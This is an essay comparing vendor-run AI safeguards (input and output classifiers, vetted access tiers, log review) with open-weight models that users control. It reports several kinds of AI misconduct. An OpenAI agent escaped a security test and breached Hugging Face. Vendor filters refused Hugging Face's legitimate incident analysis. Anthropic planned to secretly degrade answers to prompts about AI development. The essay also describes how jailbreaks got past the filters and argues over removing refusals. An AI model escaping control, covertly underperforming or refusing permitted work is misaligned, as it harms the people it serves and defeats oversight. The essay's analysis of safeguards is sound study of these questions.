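# Who controls an AI model's safety: vendor filters compared with models that users can inspect and change

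## Where a model's safety sits and who can change it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through an app or website run by the company that trained it, the vendor. The vendor wants the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and to handle others with care. It can do this by training the model, by running separate programs that check inputs and outputs, or by deciding who may use the model. Some vendors also publish their models for download, and anyone with a copy can then make most of those decisions themselves. People disagree about which arrangement is safer and who should have control, and much of the disagreement depends on where in the system a given protection is located.

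### What training leaves in the weights

A model consists of a fixed design and a very large set of numbers called weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights as the learned parameters that, combined with the design, turn an input into an output. Developers don't write the weights by hand but train the model, starting from roughly random numbers and adjusting them slightly, over an enormous number of examples, until the outputs improve.

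The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on trillions of word fragments. Models learn most of their core knowledge at this stage, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), and that knowledge is hard to remove later. A freshly pretrained model will continue almost any text, whether a recipe or a threat, and does not consistently refuse requests.

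Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Safety tuning is the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave well. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes how OpenAI fine-tuned two models that it released for download. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which it tries out answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The aim was to make the models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

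A model's knowledge and its safety behavior are stored in the same weights, not in a separate file of rules that a vendor could withhold when publishing the weights or that a user could read. Every copy of the weights therefore includes the safety tuning, and anyone with a copy may be able to undo it.

### One request through a hosted system

A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Suppose someone asks such a model for help troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, lists this as an example of "dual-use" help. A vaccine laboratory needs such help, but someone who intends harm might need it too.

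The vendor already knows something about who is asking and can adjust the model's help accordingly. Members of OpenAI's access programme for vetted life-science organisations can get somewhat wider help, while accounts that OpenAI judges risky get stricter settings. In computer security tests that called for a working demonstration of a software flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under ordinary access and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders.

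The input filter runs next. A fast classifier, a small program that sorts text by topic, checks whether the message is about biology, chemistry or hacking. The filter doesn't check a question about cake any further, but it sends the virus question to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the conversation with OpenAI's list of threats. Other vendors use the filter differently. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place.

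The model then receives the message together with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator places before the conversation. The operator may be the vendor or a developer who has built a product on the vendor's model, and sometimes both write parts of the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that when the model operates a computer for a user, the system prompt includes a policy on which actions the user must confirm. OpenAI can rewrite that policy quickly if a problem turns up, and developers can supply their own version, in both cases without retraining the model.

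Safety tuning comes into play only at this point. Astra may refuse or keep its answer general. OpenAI tests this layer with the surrounding safeguards switched off. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model alone scored 0.998 for safe handling of severe biology requests and 0.970 for dual-use ones. In higher-risk uses, another classifier checks patterns in the model's internal signals as it writes. If they resemble the start of a harmful answer, the system holds the text back until a second check clears or blocks it. The safety reasoner also serves as the output filter, checking the answer.

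Some misuse is visible only across many conversations, so the last layer acts after they have taken place. Accounts that cross a risk threshold can go to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. The consequences range from tighter filtering to a ban. None of these layers catches everything. OpenAI expects some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) to exist for any model of this kind, which is one reason to use several layers.

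Because so many safeguards sit outside the weights, two products can share a model and behave differently. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, which is for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. The vendor can also adjust these safeguards after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology questions diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Users had no part in setting the threshold before or after the update.

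Users may not be able to tell that a safeguard is at work. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to subtly lower the quality of its answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing frontier language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the plan appeared on page 13 of the system card and that an outcry followed. Without that page, users would have had little way to tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

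### The same request on the user's own computer

Now suppose the same person has downloaded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two OpenAI models mentioned above, and asks it the same question. There is no account to check, no filter screens the message, and the user sets the system prompt. The model may still refuse, because its safety tuning is part of the weights. If it answers, nothing scans the answer and OpenAI receives no log.

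When OpenAI released the model, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that some developers would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models, and that the company could not revoke access or add mitigations after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access to the model. Refusal training remains in the published model, but someone with the weights can often reverse it easily.

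A user can rebuild much of what is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a guard model (a model used as a filter) that anyone can download and configure, and OpenAI says the safety reasoner around Astra is similar. But a filter the user adds differs from a vendor's in who can switch it off. Casper and colleagues describe disabling an external filter as trivial for anyone with access to the model itself.

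Publishing a model's weights moves control to whoever runs a copy, who may or may not be the person using it. When a hospital runs an open-weight model for its staff, the staff have no access to the weights. The hospital has roughly the same control over them as a vendor would, including the power to filter and log their exchanges with the model and to bar people from using it. A company that rents out access to somebody else's open-weight model is in a similar position.

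### Owning, inspecting and modifying

Arguments about control tend to run together three powers that can come apart.

Owning a model here means having a copy that nobody else can alter or withdraw, regardless of who holds the copyright. The UK AI Security Institute counts this among the benefits of open weights, since it gives users a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. But it also prevents providers from repairing copies that users already have. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when they wrote. If that model had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better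 version but could not have changed the existing copies.

Inspecting a model means finding out what it learned, from which data, and how it will behave. People can do some of this without owning the model. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in, but ordinary customers get neither. Someone who downloads a model has much more access, because they can examine every weight and run any experiment on it, though seeing the weights is far from understanding them.

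Modifying a model means changing how it behaves. Users can do this without owning a copy, because some vendors let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, though the vendor can still withdraw the fine-tuned version. Many people who do have a copy lack the hardware or skill to retrain it.

The table covers the layers for a hosted model, an open-weight model (anyone can download, run and change the weights) and a fully open model (the vendor also publishes the training data and training code). The entries for the last two apply to users who run their own copy.

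| Layer | Hosted | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and code | See: the vendor; users get at most a summary. Change: the vendor. | See: usually the vendor alone. Change: the vendor, for its next model; users can only train further on top. | See: anyone. Change: anyone who can afford to train the model again. |
| Safety tuning, stored in the weights | See: the vendor; users see only the behaviour. Change: the vendor. | See: anyone can examine the weights, though seldom the examples behind them. Change: anyone with a copy. | See: anyone, including the examples. Change: anyone with a copy. |
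| Account check | See: the vendor; users see published rules and the outcome. Change: the vendor. | Absent unless the user adds one, who then sees and changes it. | Same as open-weight. |
| Input and output filters | See: the vendor; users see some of the effects. Change: the vendor. | Absent unless the user adds a guard model, who then sees and changes it. | Same as open-weight. |
| System prompt | See: the vendor and the developer, each their own part. Change: the same two, within limits that the vendor sets. | See and change: the user. | Same as open-weight. |
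| Review of logs | See: the vendor, subject to its privacy terms. Change: the vendor. | See and change: the user, if the user keeps logs. The vendor sees nothing. | Same as open-weight. |

Open-weight and fully open models differ only in the rows on training. The debate over the term "open source" is about those same rows.

### Why open weights are not open source

Open-source software comes with the source code its programmers wrote, so other programmers can read it, see why the program does what it does, and change it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Humans wrote the kernel, developers can study it, and anyone can rebuild the working program from the source. A language model's behaviour, by contrast, comes from training, in ways that are often impossible to explain, and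 even the vendor has trouble repeating a training run exactly. A user can change the numbers that make up the model's weights and observe what happens, but cannot read them like a program, and the material used to produce them is usually unavailable.

The Open Source Initiative tried to settle what "open source" should mean for AI by releasing version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in late October 2024. For a system to qualify, people must be free to use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Its maker must supply the weights, the complete code used to train and run it, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of all the data, even data that the maker cannot share, and a list of where to get any data that is public or for sale.

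Few well-known models meet this standard. During the drafting, volunteers found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Nearly all of these are research models. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or had incompatible licence terms. The Open Source Initiative treats these results as part of the drafting process and does not certify models.

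The dispute is over training data. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (Schneier, 2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued that training data is a neural network's source code because it is how the model gets programmed, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. He proposed calling models with secret training data "open weights" instead. Stefano Maffulli, then the initiative's executive director, replied under the post that a maker must release all the data it can legally share. Version 1.0 of the definition is worded more loosely and requires only a list of the public data used and where to find it. The initiative's FAQ is stricter, saying that makers must share any data that others may freely copy and pass on.

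Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024) that the public cannot repeat the scientific process behind a model whose training set stays private. He also said the initiative had lowered its standard so that some existing systems could meet it. He wanted it to publish recommendations and wait. But he admitted that he did not know whether fully public training data is the only way to respect users' rights, and guessed that a good answer would take at least a decade.

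The Open Source Initiative's defence is mostly practical. *Explaining the concept of Data information* lists privacy law, copyright, patents and trade secrets among the obstacles to sharing a dataset. A hospital, for example, may be allowed to train on patient records but forbidden to publish them. On this view, requiring full release would confine open-source AI to a small niche and leave medicine to closed systems. The Free Software Foundation, whose position appears in slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), would call such a medical application nonfree but grant that using it could be ethically excusable. This seems reasonable, because it keeps the meaning of "free" strict without condemning the practice.

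Some people find the definition too strict already. The OSPO Alliance's slides also record their argument that developers have made thousands of altered versions of Llama, with new capabilities, without Meta's training code. This is good evidence against the claim that a model is useless to tinkerers without its data, but it has little bearing on inspecting a model. Schneier and Kühn have the better case there, because someone who wants to know whether a model learned from poisoned or dangerous material needs to see that material, or at least an honest description of it. The initiative itself grants that training data is important for studying a model.

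Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) took a middle position, valuing the definition mainly for making clear which systems do not count as open source. Nearly a year later, FOSS Force (2025) reported that two early critics, Amanda Brock of the industry body OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition, had not changed their minds. OpenAI's terminology, at least, is now close to Schneier's suggestion. When customers ask whether the gpt-oss models are open source, OpenAI says it calls them "open models" or "open-weight", and adds that some of the surrounding tooling may remain proprietary.

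## The case for safety kept by the vendor

People who want the vendor to keep control of a model's safety don't usually claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most of the harmful questions in a field, is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

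Safeguards need someone who can watch for misuse and act on it. The vendor of a hosted model can keep logs, notice an account that keeps probing the filters, and ban it. It can tighten a filter on the day someone reports a hole, and every user gets the change at once. It can also give vetted users more access than others and, as a last resort, take the model offline. All of this depends on control over access, which the vendor gives up for every copy of the weights that people download. Supporters of vendor control therefore care more about whether a safeguard can still be fixed later than about whether its first version is good.

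### How a vendor trains a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters from a "constitution", a written list of what the filter should allow and what it should block. For chemistry, the filter should allow requests such as explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medications, and block requests for help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or scaling up their production. The allowed list is meant to keep the filter from blocking too many harmless questions.

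The researchers then turn the list into training examples. They have a model that was never trained to avoid harmful answers write both allowed and forbidden questions and answer them. Software translates and paraphrases the results and puts some of them into known jailbreak styles, and another model invents new attacks. The researchers also add harmless text from contractors.

Anthropic fine-tuned two language models on these examples to act as filters. One reads the request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each word fragment it estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops.

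Each training example for the second filter has one label for the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), but the filter has to judge from the opening words. Training therefore compares the filter's estimate with the label at every point in the answer and adds up the errors. The researchers gradually replace the estimate at each point with the highest estimate up to that point. This matches how the filter works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer for good.

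To block something new, Anthropic can rewrite the list, generate fresh examples and retrain the filters. The main model stays as it is.

### What the filters stopped and what they cost

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, and the results for one don't apply to the other. The first was a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and estimates that 183 actively took part. Participants received ten harmful questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. They filed 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours, but none described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

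However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. That is too much for a commercial service, and a filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary traffic ought to be hard to get past. One report from the test looked like a universal jailbreak until the team found an error in the software around the filter, which had let up to 128 word fragments through after the filter flagged the answer.

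The second version used smaller models, had a much longer list of allowed topics and covered only chemical weapons. Here, software generated the attacks by combining known and new jailbreak techniques. With the filters, the model refused more than 95% of the attempts that the researchers had kept out of training, compared with 14% with safety tuning alone. The filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed by 23.7%. The refusal figure is rough because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions. People got through this generation of filters at least once, since Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bug bounty that produced one universal jailbreak.

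For a smaller comparison in the 2025 paper, the researchers replayed a tenth of the human attackers' prompts against different set-ups. A model without safety tuning gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time, and safety tuning reduced that only to about 14%. Adding the input filter cut it to 2%, and using both filters cut it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because many attackers had changed the meaning of the question to get it past the filter. Still, against these determined attackers, the filters, which stay with the vendor, prevented far more harmful answers than the safety tuning stored in the model's weights.

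Cunningham, Wei and colleagues published the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in January 2026. They had found attacks that passed the older pair of filters because each filter saw only half of the exchange. They replaced the pair with one "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run, so they added a first filter that uses less compute and passes on only the suspicious cases.

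In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal signals as it writes. The model computes those signals anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which decides using a weighted average of the probe's score and the exchange classifier's score. The researchers ran this system in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and compared it with their earlier designs. A "serious hole" is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

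| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious holes per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final design with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute, since Anthropic estimates that the final design adds only roughly 1% in total. The size of the drop in refusals depends on which earlier design is used for comparison. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the new paper, the drop is about a third, and the two middle designs refused less than the final one.

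The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final design over some 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the older pair's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none by chance about one time in nine. No attacker in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that preceded it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

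### Why most flags are wrong

Refusing one request in two thousand is significant on a big service, because almost everyone who uses it is harmless. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

- Malicious requests flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
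- Share of flags that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 in 100 flags fall on users who did nothing wrong. Catching every malicious request would raise the share of correct flags only to 1%. Halving the number of wrong flags instead would raise it to about 1.9%. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless request in 105,000.

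A single flag is therefore poor grounds for banning anyone. Repeated flags are much better evidence, but counting them requires a record of who sent each request, which the vendor's logs provide. Suppose an attacker in the same example tries 20 times, and each try has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter. The attacker has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, but will also get about 19 flags. An ordinary customer who sends 20 requests has a 98% chance of getting none.

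Real requests aren't independent, though. A jailbreak that works once will often work again, so a skilled attacker may trigger few flags. A virologist may trigger many, because the filter treats all her questions alike. Vendors can address her problem by reducing the consequences of a wrong flag or by finding out who she is.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's June 2026 release used both. In April, the company had limited Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a more capable class of models, to a group of cyber defenders and firms that run critical software. It held the model back because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

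Fable 5 was that general release, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, came out the same day. Anthropic charged $10 per million word fragments of input and $50 per million of output for both models, and separated the two groups of customers by whether it had approved them.

Fable 5's filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competitor. When a filter flags a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 takes over and the user gets a notice. A mistaken flag therefore usually gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none, which makes a cautious filter more tolerable.

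Anthropic set Fable 5's filters cautiously. It said that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. The January paper's figure was 0.05% of requests, but the two aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. Anthropic had earlier blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5's filters diverted most requests in biology and chemistry. The company explained the change with an experiment on the viruses that carry gene therapies into cells. Models of this class predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models did, even without specific training for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus. As a result, a gene-therapy researcher who opened Fable 5 at launch mostly got Opus 4.8, and Anthropic admitted that the filters were stricter than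 it would like.

The filters did well against attacks. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first round of testing. These results call for some caution because Anthropic chose the testers and reported their findings itself, though it did include the unfavourable one.

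Anthropic can set safeguards by topic and by customer on a single set of weights. Partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, got Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of life scientists the reverse, with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cyber filters on.

In return, Anthropic now insists on keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through another company's platform. It wants these records because some attacks are spread over many requests and only show up when someone reads the requests together. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time a person looks at it.

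Anthropic kept the split in its September upgrade, releasing a Fable model for everyone and a Mythos model for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### OpenAI's vetted defenders

OpenAI developed a similar arrangement in a different way. It opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. Ordinary users got the standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer filter refusals when they analysed malware or checked that a patch worked, though the safeguards still blocked activities such as credential theft. A small group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less, for jobs such as authorised break-in tests.

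In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue is the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol with its system-level cyber filters removed, and OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* lists Blue as another name for that model. Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which has had further training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the models on an internal set of advanced hacking requests. Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with them off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

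Removing the filter from OpenAI's model made almost no difference, because the model was already trained to refuse. In Anthropic's experiment, safety tuning hardly helped and filters provided nearly all the protection, but Anthropic replayed prompts that people had written to defeat safeguards, whereas OpenAI measured how often its models complied with requests. Safety tuning seems to stop people who simply ask, and filters become important once people disguise what they want. Because removing the filter did not stop the refusals, OpenAI had to train a separate model for its defenders, which Anthropic did not have to do for Mythos 5.

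The applicants had reason to complain, because many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates on all the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. Giving them access could also improve security. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have chained the flaws together. The researchers told Google privately, and Google issued a fix.

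To get access, members must prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may restrict its permissive models where it keeps no record of the traffic, or where customers come through another company's platform and it can't easily see who they are. A firm may therefore have to choose between the permissive model and complete privacy.

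The programme still gives fewer customers access at its higher tiers. In November, OpenAI announced its next specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and stressed that it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Even so, Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use the model at first because of fears about misuse.

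### Uneven vendors and closed filters

The evidence so far comes from two companies that have put a lot of work into safeguards, and vendor control in general looks less impressive. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, ran the same attacks on four leading hosted models. It estimated what an attacker with its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the likely cost of finding one above $14,000.

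This outside test supports Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims about their own models. It also weakens the general argument for safety kept by the vendor, since a person whom Fable 5 turns away can try Grok next. Control over access lets a vendor protect a model but doesn't ensure that the vendor will. FAR.AI is more hopeful, because every weakness it found belongs to a known type that other vendors already defend against. The owners of the weaker models could therefore fix these weaknesses on their own servers, which nobody could do for weights that people have already downloaded. FAR.AI also warns that passing its tests doesn't prove a model is safe, that it assumed a low-effort attacker, and that experts found many more ways in.

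Customers of the same vendor can also get quite different protection depending on which model they use. When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with its earlier public models in an automated attack test, it noted that one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, has no safeguards that block cyber requests.

Vendors have most trouble answering the objection that nobody outside can audit the filter. Sharma and colleagues published their lists of allowed and blocked topics but left out other details for security reasons. That is a fair reason, since an attacker with a copy of the filter could practise against it in private, but it means customers have to trust the vendor's account. Outsiders can attack a hosted model and count how often they succeed, as FAR.AI did, but they can't measure how often it wrongly refuses harmless users in ordinary use, because only the vendor has the traffic. The figures of 0.05% and "less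 than 5% of sessions" are Anthropic's own counts. Customers also can't stop the vendor from changing the filter's threshold, or from changing or suspending the model.

A filter also has only the conversation and the account to go on, and often can't know what the answer is for.

### What customers may adjust

Vendors let customers change much of a model's behavior, within limits the vendors set. OpenAI sets out its limits in its Model Spec. Earlier versions rank instructions by authority, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. When OpenAI released one of those versions, it explained that most of the document consists of defaults that developers and users can override. OpenAI places a few hard safety boundaries, such as the one against helping to build a bomb, above any instruction from a customer.

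OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Models should now ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest sign of what that person values, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. A developer can ask for a blunter or more formal assistant, but OpenAI still sets the boundaries.

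Customers can adjust some safeguards. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a review mode that checks actions needing extra permissions before they run and can block those that might destroy something. Organisations can rewrite the policy behind that review to suit their own work, but they can't change the filter that screens their requests for signs of hacking. If the filter keeps stopping a security team, the team can rephrase the request, apply to Daybreak and wait for approval, or move the work to a model it runs itself.

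## The case for safety owned by the user

A team that moves its work to a model on its own computers leaves the vendor's filters behind, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes altered versions of open-weight models, argues that the owner should decide about those refusals too. He objects to refusals built into models that people run for themselves, but calls them "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots that anyone can reach on the web. He also says that spreading bomb-making instructions is not a worthy goal and that users are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output.

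### Whose values a model carries

When Hartford wrote, many open models had learned to hold a conversation by imitating answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too, and OpenAI's choices spread to models it had no part in building. Hartford thought these choices reflected American popular culture and law, with a liberal slant. He pointed out that there are other countries, and factions within each country, and wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each "deserve their model". Even if one correct set of values existed, he saw no reason to expect it to be OpenAI's.

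This is a good argument for letting people choose a model's values, but it doesn't justify removing safeguards. Every group on Hartford's list presumably wants a model with values. A model for devout Christians or Muslims might well refuse things that ChatGPT allows, perhaps including the erotic role-play that Hartford defends a paragraph later. These groups disagree mainly about religion, sex and politics. Hardly any of them want their model to help a stranger make a nerve agent, and pluralism gives no reason to drop a rule that communities agree on.

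Defenders can reply that vendors block more than communities agree should be blocked. Fable 5's filters diverted most questions in biology, and what vendors block can also change with the political climate. An essay that Reboot published soon after China's DeepSeek models became popular imagines an American chatbot berating a parent who asks for advice about a queer child, and notes that the DeepSeek models already refused politically sensitive questions. The essay concludes that all alignment is censorship, and that the word "alignment" hides the growing power of the companies that make the models. That definition of censorship is too broad to be very useful, since it would also cover a school that sets up its own model for its pupils. The worry about who chooses is more serious, because a few companies choose for a very large number of people and can change their minds.

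### Starting from a model without values

Hartford bases his case for models without refusals on pluralism and composable alignment, the idea that users should start from a model without built-in values and add the ones they want. He thinks the starting model must follow instructions but have no alignment of its own, because otherwise users have nothing to build on.

Suppose a hospice wants a model that will discuss high doses of morphine frankly with its nurses but never with an unknown caller. If the model has learned to avoid the whole subject, the hospice has to undo that before it can add its own rule. A model without the refusal would be more convenient, but it isn't strictly necessary. Developers already change much of a finished model's behaviour through system prompts and fine-tuning, without first removing everything the vendor put in.

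A model without refusals still has values, which it learned from an enormous amount of human writing and from example answers that somebody selected. If a user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, the model's advice will give more weight to some considerations than to others. Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals. In a comment under the essay, a reader asked how he would recognise a biased answer, and whether he would just be adding his own bias.

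The best reply is probably that composable alignment needs only a model that won't resist the next person's choices, not a perfectly neutral one. That claim is more modest and more plausible, but it means that users begin with values that nobody has written down. The plan also relies on users' goodwill to add safeguards, since people who download a model without refusals can use it as it is. Whether those who try to add safeguards succeed is a separate question.

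Switzerland's Apertus offers choice in a different way. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025 as a fully open model. The developers trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of the data is not in English. Its technical report contains a "Swiss AI Charter", a list of principles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. The developers scored possible answers to contested questions against the charter and trained the model towards the higher-scoring ones.

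Someone in another country who doesn't share Swiss ideas about consensus can read the charter, object to a principle and train a copy of the model on a different one. Apertus therefore provides much of the pluralism Hartford asks for, while starting from declared values. But a charter shows only what the developers intended, so people still have to test whether the model follows it. As at OpenAI, a small team wrote the charter.

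### Refusals that block legitimate work

Hartford's main example of blocked work is fiction. A novelist may need help writing characters who torture and murder, and many models refused. He also defends curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how a bomb works is completely different from building one. He is right that a curious person does nothing wrong by asking. But a bomber may ask the same question, and a vendor that can't tell them apart has to give both the same answer.

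A much stronger example came in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

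Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the attacker was an OpenAI model that had broken out of a security test with no human directing it. OpenAI had lost control of its model, and vendors' safeguards then hindered Hugging Face.

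Even so, Hugging Face wrote that the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its practical lesson was to have a capable model tested and ready on one's own computers before an attack. The case supports owning a copy of a model more than it supports removing refusals. Hugging Face doesn't mention altering GLM-5.2, so any safety tuning by Z.ai apparently didn't stop the work.

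Vendors have reason not to trust everyone who claims to be under attack. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) reports that attackers in other recent breaches got models to help by passing off their work as legitimate defence. Programmes such as OpenAI's Daybreak address this by vetting defenders in advance, but that does little to help a firm that has not applied before it finds an intruder.

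### What ownership settles

Hartford's remaining argument is about property. His toaster toasts when he wants and his knife cuts what he wants, so he thinks a model on his own computer should not get to decide whether to answer him. He writes, "I do not want it arguing with me."

This argument is convincing for many requests. If a model refuses to help an adult explore a dark fantasy in private, argue about religion or plan a dangerous climb, a company has overruled her on a matter that hardly affects anyone else.

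The comparison is much weaker when other people could get hurt. Owning a knife doesn't give someone the right to hurt others with it. Car owners need a licence and insurance and must obey speed limits, and most of these rules apply before anyone has an accident. So ordinary ideas about property already allow rules that restrict owners in advance when the danger to others is large enough. Unlike a toaster, a language model can also supply knowledge that its owner lacks.

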